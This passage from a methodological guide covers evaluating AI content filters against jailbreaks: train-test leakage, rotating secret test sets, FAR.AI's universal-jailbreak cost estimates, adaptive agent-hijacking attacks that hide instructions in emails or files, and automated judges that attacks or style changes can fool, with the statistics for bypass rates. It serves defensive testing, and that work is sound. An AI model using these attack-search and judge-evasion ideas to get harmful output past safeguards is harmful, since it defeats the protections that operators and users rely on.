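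Fomin compared the two methods using the AUC, the chance that a classifier scores a randomly chosen malicious text higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. For Llama-3.1-8B, the AUC was 0.996 with pooled data and 0.912 with whole datasets left out, so the share of misranked pairs rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. Across four language models, the AUC fell by 0.080 to 0.165.

A likely reason is that each dataset has a recognisable style. Eleven of them contain only malicious or only harmless texts, so a classifier that recognises the source can infer the label from that alone. Fomin trained a separate classifier to identify the source, and it was right 96.6% of the time. Still, Fomin doesn't claim to have found the cause, because removing 14 features that depended heavily on particular datasets barely changed the results.

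Six of the datasets have official test samples, which allows a comparison between texts of similar difficulty. Accuracy on these sources was 1 to 25 points higher when the classifier had trained on other texts from the same source. On one dataset, it was 94.5% with that training and 69.1% without. Unfamiliarity alone can lower accuracy substantially, but even the largest of these gaps is less than half of Qwen3Guard's 57-point drop. The comparison is rough because the classifiers differ, but it suggests that difficulty accounts for much of the drop Young found.

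Someone who trains a filter can use Fomin's method directly, and should also keep all variants of a jailbreak template on the same side of the train-test split. An operator who buys a finished guard model usually can't retrain it, so the nearest equivalent is to test it on a source the vendor has never had, such as the operator's own logs.

### Keeping part of the test secret

MLCommons doesn't publish the attacks in its jailbreak benchmark, partly to stop developers from tuning their models to those attacks. Its general safety benchmark has more than 24,000 prompts in each language, divided between a public practice set and a private official one. Developers can use the practice set to find faults, but the official score comes from prompts they haven't seen.

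Keeping test items secret prevents outsiders from correcting them. Chouldechova and colleagues could audit the political requests because Chu's team had published them. Maple and colleagues address this by letting authorised auditors and trusted researchers examine the withheld material. A smaller organisation can ask a colleague who didn't write the items to check them against the policy.

Secret items can also leak. When a tester sends one to a hosted filter, the provider receives a copy. Chouldechova and colleagues describe how a development team might train a new version on a benchmark without the evaluators knowing, so that its scores would no longer be comparable with the old version's.

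*Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues, 2026) recommends planting canaries, which are unique random strings, in the test data. If a model later reproduces one, it has almost certainly been exposed to the data. This doesn't work for a classifier that returns only a score, but the tester can instead write new items similar to some of the secret ones and check whether the classifier does noticeably worse on them than on the originals.

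### Refreshing the test

A test set goes out of date even if it never leaks. Abdelnabi and colleagues, who study security tests for AI agents, point out that researchers used intrusion-detection datasets from the early 1990s for more than a decade, even though they were obsolete within two years. Jailbreaks can gain and lose popularity within months. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) used votes on Jailbreak Chat, a website for sharing jailbreak prompts, to estimate which prompts were popular during 2023, and found that different ones dominated at different times. The estimates come from a model of how users choose prompts, so they are only a rough guide to actual use.

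Once a jailbreak spreads, developers can train their filters on it or write a rule against it. An unchanged test that includes it then becomes easier to pass, even if the filter is no better at catching anything else. The test also contains none of the attacks invented since it was built. An operator who reruns it each quarter could therefore see the bypass rate fall while more harmful answers reach users.

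Abdelnabi and colleagues compare a good security test to a consumer price index, which tracks a basket of goods that changes as people's purchases change. They suggest keeping some tasks stable for comparison over time and adding a live set based on recent material. For a content filter, an operator could turn this into a quarterly routine:

1. Run a secret core of unchanged items on the current filter and compare the result with earlier quarters.
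2. Replace a fixed share of the remaining items, say a third, with attacks from recent logs, incident reports and research.
3. Before retiring the old items, run them and their replacements on the same version of the filter.
4. Report the core and the rotating part separately.

Running old and new items together on the same filter keeps a change in the test from being mistaken for a change in the filter. Suppose the retiring items have a bypass rate of 4% and their replacements have a rate of 9%. The difference comes from the test, so the operator should compare next quarter's result for the new items with 9%. The core also needs replacing if it leaks, or if the filter catches so much of it that further improvement would no longer show. The operator should then run the old and new cores side by side for at least one quarter.

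Automation can supply some of the new items. *Jailbreak Distillation* (2025) describes a method that runs existing attacks on newer models, adds the resulting prompts to a pool and selects a new test from it. A newly published attack can go through the same process. The method takes little human effort, but it produces only attacks that someone has already turned into software. The operator still has to add others by hand, including simple claims to have permission, like those in the Talos logs.

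## Choosing how hard the test attackers try

Two teams can test the same filter with the same harmful requests and get very different bypass rates because one tried harder. So even with a finished test set, an operator must decide how testers will disguise the requests and how long they will keep trying. There are roughly four levels of effort. Testers can replay a fixed set of known attacks, use software to recombine parts of known attacks, have experts write attacks, or let attackers adapt each attempt to the filter's response to the previous one.

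| Attackers | If they get through | If they don't |
|---|---|---|
| Replay known attacks | Anyone who can search the web could do it | New attacks may work, as may known ones with small changes |
| Recombine known attacks with software | Someone with modest tools and money could do it | Ideas outside the toolkit may work |
| Experts writing attacks in advance | Someone with experience could do it | Weak points that take trial and error to find may remain |
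| Adapt to the filter's responses | A determined attacker could do it with the same effort | More time or a different team may succeed |

Low-effort tests are worth running first because an attack that works for a beginner also works for an expert. If the filter blocks these attacks, the operator has still learned little about how well it would stop stronger attackers.

### Replaying known attacks

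MLCommons uses known attacks to measure how much a model's safety declines under pressure. Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate Security*, describe version 0.5 of its jailbreak benchmark, a draft, and define the "Resilience Gap":

Resilience Gap = share of safe answers to plain requests − share of safe answers under attack

In MLCommons' example, a model that answers safely 80% of the time normally and 60% of the time under attack has a gap of 20 percentage points. MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* reports an average gap of 19.81 points across 39 text models, 35 of which received a lower safety grade under attack.

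The gap separates the effect of the attacks from weaknesses the model already had, but it's misleading without the two rates used to calculate it. A model that drops from 99% safe to 89% under attack has a gap of 10 points. One that drops from 60% to 55% has a gap of only 5, but it gives unsafe answers under attack about four times as often. The gap can also be negative, as it was for three of the five larger models that Maple and colleagues tested with a later version of the benchmark.

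Version 0.5 used publicly known, single-message attacks in English. Its automated judge had a false safe rate of 17.1% and a false unsafe rate of 29.7%. If the judge passed that share of unsafe answers and flagged that share of safe ones in both runs, the measured gap between the runs would be about half the true gap (1 − 0.171 − 0.297 = 0.53).

Known attacks are most useful for checking that old faults haven't come back. OpenAI did this for its GPT-6 Astra model, replaying jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing before running new automated attacks. In OpenAI's own cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but an attacker who can switch methods needs only one that works.

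### Recombined and expert attacks: the FAR.AI leaderboard

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, tested the two middle levels of effort in mid-2026 (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, *AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). Its testers attacked the flagship models of four companies through their public programming interfaces, so the results cover each model together with any filters its provider runs. The testers tried to get help with five kinds of harm: chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear, explosive and cyber.

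The team used 360 harmful requests, 72 in each domain. Half are technical requests that are harmful but state no bad intention. A language model with its safeguards bypassed wrote the candidates, other models and the researchers filtered them, and two outside specialists reviewed each one. The other half state their harmful purpose openly, and no specialist reviewed those. A jailbreak that worked on only one half would succeed on 50% of a domain's requests, below the 75% the team required.

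To build the attacks, Timm and colleagues broke jailbreaks down into 67 building blocks, most of them adapted from public sources. These can form more than 100 million combinations, which the team calls variants. Software drew 1,000 variants at random, spread evenly over 23 core strategies. One experienced tester specified another 500, also spread evenly, choosing the additions that tend to work in practice.

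Running all 1,500 variants on all 360 requests against four models would have taken more than two million attempts. The team instead used three stages, with a separate decision for each variant, model and domain:

| Stage | Requests per domain | Successes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 4 |
| 2 | 24 different ones | 12 |
| 3 | All 72 | 54 (75%) |

The first stage took 240,000 attempts. It probably discarded few good attacks, since a variant with a 75% chance of success on each request would fail to reach four out of eight only about 3% of the time. Timm and colleagues call a variant that passes the third stage a universal jailbreak for that model and domain. The counts below include every variant that was universal in at least one domain:

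| Model | Found among 1,000 random variants | Found among 500 expert variants | Average cost per random find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |

The expert's variants were about 12 times as likely as random ones to be universal jailbreaks against Grok, and 26 times as likely against Gemini. But the expert mostly exploited the same weaknesses. Across the ten combinations of the two models and five domains, the success rates of random and expert attacks had a rank correlation of 0.93, where 1 would mean an identical order. An operator can therefore use a low-effort random search to find where a system is weak, but not to estimate how often a skilled attacker would get through.

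The counts are probably too low. When the researchers compared their automated judge with human labels on 600 answers, the judge missed 23.6% of the successful jailbreaks, and 33% of those in biology. If it always missed a third of the successes in biology, even an attack that worked every time would score about 67%, below the 75% cut-off. The judge can't miss successes that evenly, because the expert's variants included ten universal jailbreaks in biology against the older Grok 4.3. But its errors still make it less reassuring that random search found none in biology against Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro.

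### How FAR.AI calculates the cost

The $58 and $278 figures are the amount spent attacking each model with random variants, divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. They imply that FAR.AI spent about $3,700 on Grok and $5,000 on Gemini. The other two models have no such figure because FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks for them this way.

For the lower bound, Timm and colleagues imagine an attacker who wants just one universal jailbreak and tries variants in random order. The attacker tests each variant on eight requests and drops it if fewer than four succeed. Survivors get a full test on 103 requests, the smallest number that can reliably distinguish a 75% success rate from an 85% one by the team's standards (a 5% chance of wrongly accepting a variant and an 80% chance of recognising a good one). The expected cost is:

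Cost = c × [8 + s × (103 − 8)] × (V / W) × R

Here c is the average price of a query, s is the share of variants that pass the first test, V is the number of variants, and W is the number expected to pass both tests. R is a correction of 1 or more that increases the cost when the successful variants are close copies of one another. Suppose a query costs $0.10, 10% of 1,000 variants pass the first test, 20 are expected to pass both, and R is 1.5. The attacker sends an average of 17.5 queries per variant and tries 50 variants, so the expected cost is 0.10 × 17.5 × 50 × 1.5, or about $131.

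The correction for copies is debatable. If 20 of 1,000 variants work, a variant picked at random has a 2% chance of working whether or not the 20 resemble one another. R is better understood as reflecting a judgement that a model with 20 separate weaknesses is more exposed than a model with one.

When no variant works, W is zero and the formula gives an infinite cost. Timm and colleagues then set W to about 3, the largest expected number of successes consistent with finding none, at 95% confidence. This gives a lower bound of $14,200 on the average cost of such a search, so a lucky attacker could pay much less.

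The bound depends more on how much FAR.AI searched than on how strong a particular model is. It is $14,200 in all 12 cases where random search found nothing, including biology for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The figures therefore can't show whether Claude Fable 5 is harder to break than GPT-5.6 Sol, or whether either is harder to break in biology than Grok 4.5.

FAR.AI's headline figure, that costs vary "over a hundredfold", comes from comparing the simple division for Grok with the imagined attacker for the strongest models. If the imagined attacker is used for both, a universal jailbreak for Grok costs $102 to $206 in the four domains where the team found one, and the lower bound for the strongest models is about 70 to 140 times higher. If the attacker skips the quick test and gives every variant the full one, Grok's cost rises to between $719 and $954, and the bound is only 15 to 20 times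 higher. The true differences could be far larger, because nobody knows how far the strongest models' costs are above the bound. The models ranked in the same order under every setting the team tried.

The order of the domains is less stable. The launch announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives Grok a cost of $24 in cyber by simple division, which makes cyber its weakest domain. For the imagined attacker, cyber is the most expensive of the four domains at $206. This second calculation discounts near-copies and variants that barely reach the cut-off, which may explain the reversal. An operator can rely on these figures to rank models, but should be wary of using them to decide which domain needs work first.

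All the dollar figures assume the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools. The team checked whether answers were specific and relevant, but not whether they were correct, so some of the jailbreaks it counted may have produced instructions that don't work.

### The Minimal Standard and what it leaves out

Timm and colleagues also published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards based on the same attacks. A model meets it only if its defences prevent every known or easily discovered version of these jailbreaks from reliably producing usable help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. Other companies already run defences that stop these attacks, so a developer whose model fails has neglected something known to be possible.

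Meeting the standard means much less, because FAR.AI left out adaptive attacks. It fixed both the random and the expert variants in advance. Some included scripted follow-up messages, but nobody revised an attack after seeing a model's response. Timm and colleagues say that a live search for every variant and request would have cost too much, and that adaptive methods can be especially effective against the most robust systems, where fixed attacks tend to stop making progress. The zeros for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol therefore come from a test without the attacks most likely to have bypassed those models' guardrails.

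### Attackers who adapt

A January 2025 experiment on a now-obsolete model shows how much adaptation can matter. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, studied agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, file or website so that an AI agent reading it does something its user never asked for. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes tests on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the models most resistant to such attacks.

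Testers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) developed new attacks on an agent using some of the tasks in a simulated workplace, then tried them on tasks they had set aside. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the strongest existing attack. The new attacks also worked in three other simulated settings. In a separate comparison, CAISI tried five malicious tasks 25 times each, and the average success rate rose from 57% with one try to 80% with 25. A test limited to the old attacks, with one try each, would have made the agent look much safer than it was.

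Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues point out in *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) that adaptive attackers later defeated many published defences whose designers had reported almost no failures.

Adapting attacks to a defence can take a while to improve results, so a short adaptive test may be misleading. *Rethinking LLM Jailbreak Evaluation* (2026) compares attacks selected with the defence in mind with attacks selected without considering it. On Gemma 3, the risk remaining after the defence acted was about 0.87 for the defence-aware attacks, compared with 0.57 for the others. On Qwen 3.8, where risk stayed below 0.05 throughout, the defence-aware attacks did slightly worse than the others when testers were limited to 4 or 8 probes and slightly better with 16.

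Competitions bring in many adaptive attackers at once. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes one in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 models. Every model failed at least once, but the number of successful attacks differed sharply between models, and that difference is more useful to an operator choosing one.

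Attacks that beat the more robust models were particularly likely to work on weaker ones too, but the reverse was not true. If the same holds for content filters, an operator with a small budget should start with attacks that have beaten well-defended systems, because they will reveal more than attacks that have worked only on weakly defended ones.

### Measuring effort in hours

UK AISI often measures how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. It defines this as an attack that works across a range of malicious requests and draws out answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to get help with biological misuse from the earlier system and more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, to get it from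 the later one. By then, UK AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested.

These times depend on what the testers already know. In the 10-minute case, the expert found and applied a publicly known weakness. The later system took longer because it required a new jailbreak. Anyone who obtained the finished jailbreak could presumably use it within minutes, until the developer fixed the fault. UK AISI expects a novice to take far longer than its experts to develop a similar attack.

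Davies (2025), who leads the team that produces the figures, calls time a "pretty rough metric" in *State of Jailbreaks*. The same talk reports that breaking one model took about 5 hours for biological misuse but 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Among the latest models from different companies, some took about 30 minutes to break and others 5 hours. Safeguards against biological misuse have received special investment, so an operator who mainly needs to stop fraud or harassment can't assume that a vendor's best figure applies.

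*Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The Star, 2026) reported in May that Davies' team got hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model in about six hours. A few weeks later, FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak in GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The two tests aren't directly comparable, since the versions may differ and OpenAI may have fixed the fault in between. Even so, skilled people with most of a working day may well succeed where 1,500 prepared variants fail.

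### Putting different attacks on one scale

Many comparisons of attacks allow some attacks more tries than others, a flaw that Chouldechova and colleagues criticised. *Fair ASR* (2026) corrects this by giving every attack the same number of calls to the target model.

Testers can also measure how much a defense raises the cost of a successful jailbreak. *TRACE* (2026) defines this cost as the average spending per request divided by the success rate, then divides it by the same figure for the undefended model. Suppose attackers average 20 tries per request against a filtered model and succeed on 10% of requests, which is 200 tries per success. Without the filter, they average 4 tries and succeed on 80% of requests, which is 5 tries per success. If each try costs the same, the filter makes a jailbreak 40 times as expensive. The success rate falls only by a factor of eight, so it would understate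 the filter's value to an operator whose attackers have limited time or money.

Calls and tries are still crude units, because one attack may need much more computing per try than another. Ehghaghi and colleagues therefore count floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs. They borrow the idea of a work factor, the effort needed to break a system, from traditional computer security. In their example, one model complies immediately and another refuses nine times before complying. With a limit of ten tries, both have an attack success rate of 100%.

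Their alternative is a risk-compute curve. The horizontal axis shows the average computing used per request, and the vertical axis shows the share of requests that have succeeded by then. One summary figure is the computing needed to reach 50% success. For two sizes of the open model Qwen2.5, in trillions of operations, it was:

| Attack | 0.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters | Increase |
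|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-based (uses the model's internals to optimise a prompt) | 20.0 | 399.7 | 20 times |
| Template-based (inserts the request into ready-made wording) | 8.2 | 22.8 | 2.8 times |

Against the larger model, templates succeeded on 94% of requests within ten tries and took far less computing than the gradient-based attack, so an attacker would have little reason to use the latter. Testing with the gradient-based attack alone makes the model seem better protected than it is. When comparing defences, the operator should look at the attack that works on each with the least computing.

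Curves can also cross, in which case the better model depends on the attacker's compute budget. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared Qwen3-4B with a version given extra safety training. The original was more robust at small budgets to an attack in which another language model keeps rewriting the prompt, but the safety-trained version was more robust at larger ones. The safety-trained version did worse against the gradient-based attack at every budget.

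The summary figure is infinite for any attack that never reaches a 50% success rate, even if the attack often works. For one version of the open model Tulu 3, it was infinite for both the gradient-based and the rewriting attack, although they succeeded on 31% and 42% of requests within ten tries. An operator who can't tolerate a bypass rate of 5% should instead calculate the computing needed to reach 5%.

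Ehghaghi and colleagues tested only open models with up to 8 billion parameters, allowed at most ten tries, and left out attacks designed around a particular defence. Computing power is also an incomplete measure of effort for a hosted product, because it doesn't include an expert's working time or the risk that the provider will close the attacker's account.

Most operators can draw a simpler curve from the log of attempts described earlier if they record the price of each query and the minutes each tester spends. They can then report a result such as "no universal jailbreak in 40 hours by two experienced testers who could see the filter's verdicts, with $2,000 of queries", and state the cut-off they used for "universal". If the curve levels off well before the budget runs out, more of the same attack probably won't help, though a different attack might. If the curve is still rising when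 testing ends, the final bypass rate depends largely on when the testers stopped.

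## Judging the answers and stating the uncertainty

After each test attack, a judge decides whether the answer was harmful. The judge can be a person, but large tests usually use a language model because people can't read hundreds of thousands of answers. If the judge makes mistakes, the 3% end-to-end rate in the earlier example is wrong, even if the tester counted correctly. Chance also affects the rate, because the 1,000 requests are only a sample of what attackers might send.

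### What the judge looks for

Two judges can disagree simply because they follow different rules. Timm and colleagues told FAR.AI's labellers to count an answer as a jailbreak only if it addressed the attacker's goal and gave specific, usable guidance. Whether the answer began with an apology or with "Sure" made no difference.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), a study of automated judges, used a looser rule than FAR.AI's. Its labellers scored answers from 1 (an explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance) and counted anything scoring 3 or higher as harmful, including incomplete instructions with heavy caveats. A model that tends to give vague, partial answers would have a higher bypass rate under this rule. The tester should therefore take the rule from the written policy and settle it before anyone reads the answers.

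The judge should also be a different model from the output filter. A guard model that has passed an answer as safe will almost always pass it again as the judge, so the measured end-to-end bypass rate would be close to zero no matter how many harmful answers got through.

### How the judge's errors change the rate

A judge has a hit rate (TPR, the share of harmful answers it recognises) and a false alarm rate (FPR, the share of harmless answers it calls harmful). Chouldechova and colleagues show how these combine:

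observed rate = TPR × true rate + FPR × (1 − true rate)

The first term is the harmful answers that the judge recognised, and the second is the harmless ones it wrongly added. Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (observed rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Suppose the judge labels 80 of 1,000 answers harmful, an observed rate of 8%, and has a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.05. The true rate is (0.08 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05), or about 3.5%, which is about 35 harmful answers. The judge flagged about 32 of them, along with about 48 harmless ones, so the reported rate is more than twice the true one.

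False positives raise the observed rate and misses lower it. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that the two errors cancel out when the true rate equals FPR / (FPR + miss rate), where the miss rate is 1 − TPR. For this judge, that is 0.05 / 0.15, or 33%. The observed rate is too high below 33% and too low above it, so this judge would make a good filter look worse than it is and a very bad one look better.

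If the observed rate is lower than the FPR, the formula gives a negative result. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which applies the same correction to reviews of scientific papers, replaces negative results with zero. A zero produced this way doesn't show that nothing got through, because the negative result may only mean that the estimated FPR was too high.

False alarms also accumulate over repeated tries. If the judge wrongly marks 1% of harmless answers as harmful, 50 independent tries per request will produce at least one apparent bypass on about 40% of requests, even if the model never gives a harmful answer.

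### Checking a judge against human labels

Measuring the judge's error rates requires answers that people have labelled. FAR.AI's automated judge used GPT-5.4-mini to score how fully each answer complied, how relevant it was to the request, and how much of a prepared list of harmful details it contained. An answer counted as a success only if it passed all three checks.

Five members of FAR.AI's testing team labelled the 600 answers, and a second person independently labelled a fifth of them as a check. Agreement was 0.80 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Compared with these labels, the judge missed 74 of the 260 jailbreaks (28.5%) and wrongly flagged 10 of the 340 other answers (2.9%).

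Reviewers then relabelled the 84 answers on which the judge and the labeller disagreed, without seeing either verdict. They agreed with the judge on 18 of them, which reduced its miss rate to 23.6% and its false alarm rate to 2.3%. But relabelling only the disagreements can only lower these rates. The judge and the labeller may both have been wrong about some of the 516 answers on which they agreed, and the reviewers didn't check those.

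The miss rate also depends on how the team chose the answers. For Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the team selected roughly equal numbers of answers that the judge had labeled successful jailbreaks and failed ones. The final counts for these two models imply that 188 of the 194 answers labeled successful were in fact jailbreaks (97%), as were 58 of the 206 labeled failed (28%).

If the judge flags only 200 of 1,000 answers in a full test and the same percentages apply, about 194 of the flagged answers and 225 of the other 800 would be jailbreaks. The true success rate would be 42% instead of 20%, and the judge would have missed more than half of the jailbreaks. The 28% rate among unflagged answers won't apply to every model. In a random sample of 200 answers from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, the final labels included no jailbreaks.

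A tester who wants a TPR and FPR for the correction formula should therefore label a random sample of answers. If harmful answers are rare, a random sample may contain too few of them to measure the TPR. The tester can then label some flagged answers and some passed ones, and use a different formula:

true rate = (harmful share of flagged answers × observed rate) + (harmful share of passed answers × (1 − observed rate))

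### Judges under attack

Attacks can change how an answer looks as well as whether it is harmful, so a judge that works on ordinary answers may fail on answers produced by a jailbreak. *A Coin Flip for Safety* tested this with 100 harmful requests, five attack methods and four open models. An automated judge called StrongREJECT first selected the answers it considered harmful, and people then labelled 6,642 of them. They found only 1,437 harmful, or 22%. (The paper prints the percentages for harmful and harmless answers the wrong way round.)

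The researchers then tested four other judges, including LlamaGuard 3, on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers for each pairing of model and attack. On average, the judges did only slightly better than chance.

This near-chance accuracy may not be typical of automated judges, because StrongREJECT had already removed the answers it scored as safe, including most of the obvious refusals, which any judge would get right. It had misjudged all the harmless answers that remained, so other judges were likely to misjudge them too. But these answers also determine a reported success rate, because an attack that makes thousands of attempts per request is counted as successful if just one such answer is judged harmful.

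Some attacks can increase the number of answers that a judge wrongly flags as harmful. One optimisation-based attack in the study used a judge's score to revise its prompts, so it could end up producing answers that merely look harmful to a judge. Attacks that generate many answers and keep the one a judge rates most harmful can unintentionally have the same effect. *A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several flagged answers for each request and multiplying the reported success rate by the share that people confirm as harmful.

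That multiplication corrects for false alarms but not for misses. In the FAR.AI illustration above, it would change the reported 20% to 19%, although the true rate was 42%. The researchers labelled only flagged answers because nearly all the others were refusals or irrelevant, which is reasonable for attacks that mostly fail. For attacks that often succeed, the tester also needs to label some of the unflagged answers.

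Judges can also miss harmful answers because of how the answers are written. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, found that changing the style of the answers could raise a judge's miss rate by up to 24 percentage points on the same dataset. When they altered answers specifically to evade the judge, some judges classified every harmful answer as safe. A low measured bypass rate may therefore mean that the attack got harmful answers past both the filter and the judge.

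### The same judge on two systems

A judge can rank two systems wrongly even if it is equally accurate on both. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks succeed half the time against each of two systems, and the judge is right about 80% of the answers from each. The observed rates are 46% and 60%. The judge's error rates, worked back from these figures, explain the difference:

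| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 50% | 50% |
| Judge's hit rate (TPR) | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| Judge's false alarm rate (FPR) | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Judge's accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Observed success rate | 46% | 60% |

The judge applies a narrower definition of harm to System A's answers, so System A looks safer. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a real case in which two judges often mistook a distinctive safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for a harmful answer, an error they rarely made with other models. Judges' error rates can also differ between attack methods. For example, jailbreaks that add strings of nonsense to a prompt may produce more garbled answers, which some judges count as successes.

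Correcting both systems with one shared pair of error rates makes the problem worse. Averaging the two columns gives a TPR of 0.83 and an FPR of 0.23. The corrected rates are 38% for System A and 62% for System B, so the false gap grows from 14 points to 23. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) finds that this effect can be severe when TPR − FPR is small, because the correction divides by that difference. The tester should label answers from each system separately, and from each type of attack if the budget allows.

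### An interval for a rate

Suppose the judge is perfect and 3 of 100 requests succeed. The usual textbook interval, p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), runs from −0.3% to 6.3%, although a bypass rate can't be negative. The Wilson interval avoids this and is more reliable for small samples and rates near zero:

[p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate, n is the number of independent items, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The interval is 1.0% to 8.5% for 3 of 100, and 2.1% to 4.3% for 30 of 1,000. Intervals can be wide for small groups. For example, FAR.AI's judge missed 33% of biology jailbreaks, but there were only 60 of them, so the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 23% to 46%.

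A Wilson interval doesn't account for the judge's errors. For the earlier example, with 80 of 1,000 answers flagged, it runs from 6.5% to 9.8% and excludes the corrected rate of 3.5%. Testing more requests would only narrow the interval around the wrong value.

Lee and colleagues give an interval that also reflects how well the tester knows the judge's error rates. Apart from some adjustments for small samples, it uses this variance:

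variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − t)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/m₀ + t² × TPR(1 − TPR)/m₁] / (TPR − FPR)²

Here t is the corrected rate, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of harmless and harmful answers that people labelled. If the judge's error rates in the example came from 100 answers of each kind, the 95% interval for the true rate is 0% to 8.1%, which is too wide to be much use. With 1,000 harmless answers and the same 100 harmful ones, the interval is 1.1% to 6.2%.

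Labelling extra harmless answers helps so much because nearly all the answers in the test are harmless, so an error in the FPR changes the result far more than an error of similar size in the TPR. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling a small pilot set first, perhaps ten answers of each kind, and using it to decide how to divide the remaining labelling between the two kinds.

### No successes in 720 attempts

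If a test of n independent attempts produces no bypasses, the true bypass rate could still be above zero, with a 95% upper bound of roughly 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no bypasses in n attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n.

A test of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, shows why it matters what n counts. In auto mode, a classifier checks the agent's actions so that the user doesn't have to approve each one. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs. The testers built 72 scenarios for agent hijacking, the hidden-instruction attack described earlier, and ran each one ten times. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode.

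If the 720 attempts were independent, the upper bound would be 3/720, or about 0.4%. But ten runs of one scenario, which statisticians call a cluster, are likely to have similar results, because an agent that detects a trick once will probably detect it again. At the extreme, all ten runs of a scenario always have the same result, so the test has only 72 independent results and the upper bound is 3/72, or about 4%.

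Between these extremes, the effective number of attempts is n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ), where m is the number of runs per scenario and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same scenario. With ρ at 0.5, the 720 attempts are equivalent to about 131 independent ones, and the bound is 2.3%. Testers can't estimate ρ when every attempt has failed, so 4% is the safer figure to report. It means, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about 4% of scenarios like these would succeed at least once in ten runs.

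Clustering also matters when some attacks succeed. Attacks using the same scenarios succeeded in 42 of 720 attempts (5.83%) against GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's coding agent Codex, with Codex's own automatic review running. Treating the attempts as independent gives an interval of 4.3% to 7.8%. But the 42 successes could have come from as few as five scenarios, which would widen the interval to roughly 0.5% to 11%.

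A tester who has the results for each scenario can calculate the interval using a cluster bootstrap. The computer draws 72 scenarios at random from the original 72, allowing repeats and keeping all ten runs of each, and calculates the success rate. It repeats this thousands of times and takes the middle 95% of these rates as the interval. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* did this with 82 scientific papers, and also varied the judge's error rates in each of 10,000 rounds to account for uncertainty in those rates. The method doesn't work for a test with no successes, because every draw would also have none and the interval would run from zero to zero.

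Both the 0.4% and 4% bounds apply only to attacks like those in the set. Trajectory Labs had optimised the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, so the test didn't cover attackers adapting to the newer models. Even without auto mode and with permission checks switched off, the attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models only 0.09% of the time on average, which would be two successes in 2,160 attempts if the average covers the same three models. The test could therefore show very little about how much protection auto mode adds. Crosley reports in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that an outside researcher later used one attack to hijack Opus 5 in auto mode in three of five runs. With so few runs, the Wilson interval is wide, from 23% to 88%.

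### Comparing two filters on the same items

An operator choosing between two filters should test both on the same harmful requests and record the pair of results for each request. In this invented example, filter A misses 60 of 1,000 requests and filter B misses 40:

| | B blocks | B misses |
|---|---|---|
| A blocks | 930 | 10 |
| A misses | 30 | 30 |

McNemar's test uses only the 40 requests on which the filters disagree, because the 960 on which they agree don't help to show which is better. If the filters were equally good, each would miss about 20 of the 40. Instead, A missed 30 and B missed 10. The test statistic is (30 − 10)² / (30 + 10) = 10, well above the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level. Equally good filters would differ by at least this much about 0.2% of the time. A test that treated the two filters' results as coming from separate samples of requests would put that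 chance at about 4%. The 95% interval for B's advantage is 0.8 to 3.2 percentage points.

When the filters disagree on only a few requests, the tester should calculate the exact chance that a fair coin, tossed once for each disagreement, would give a split at least as uneven as the one observed. If the filters disagree on 12 requests and B does better on 9 of them, that chance is about 15%, so the result doesn't clearly show that B is better.

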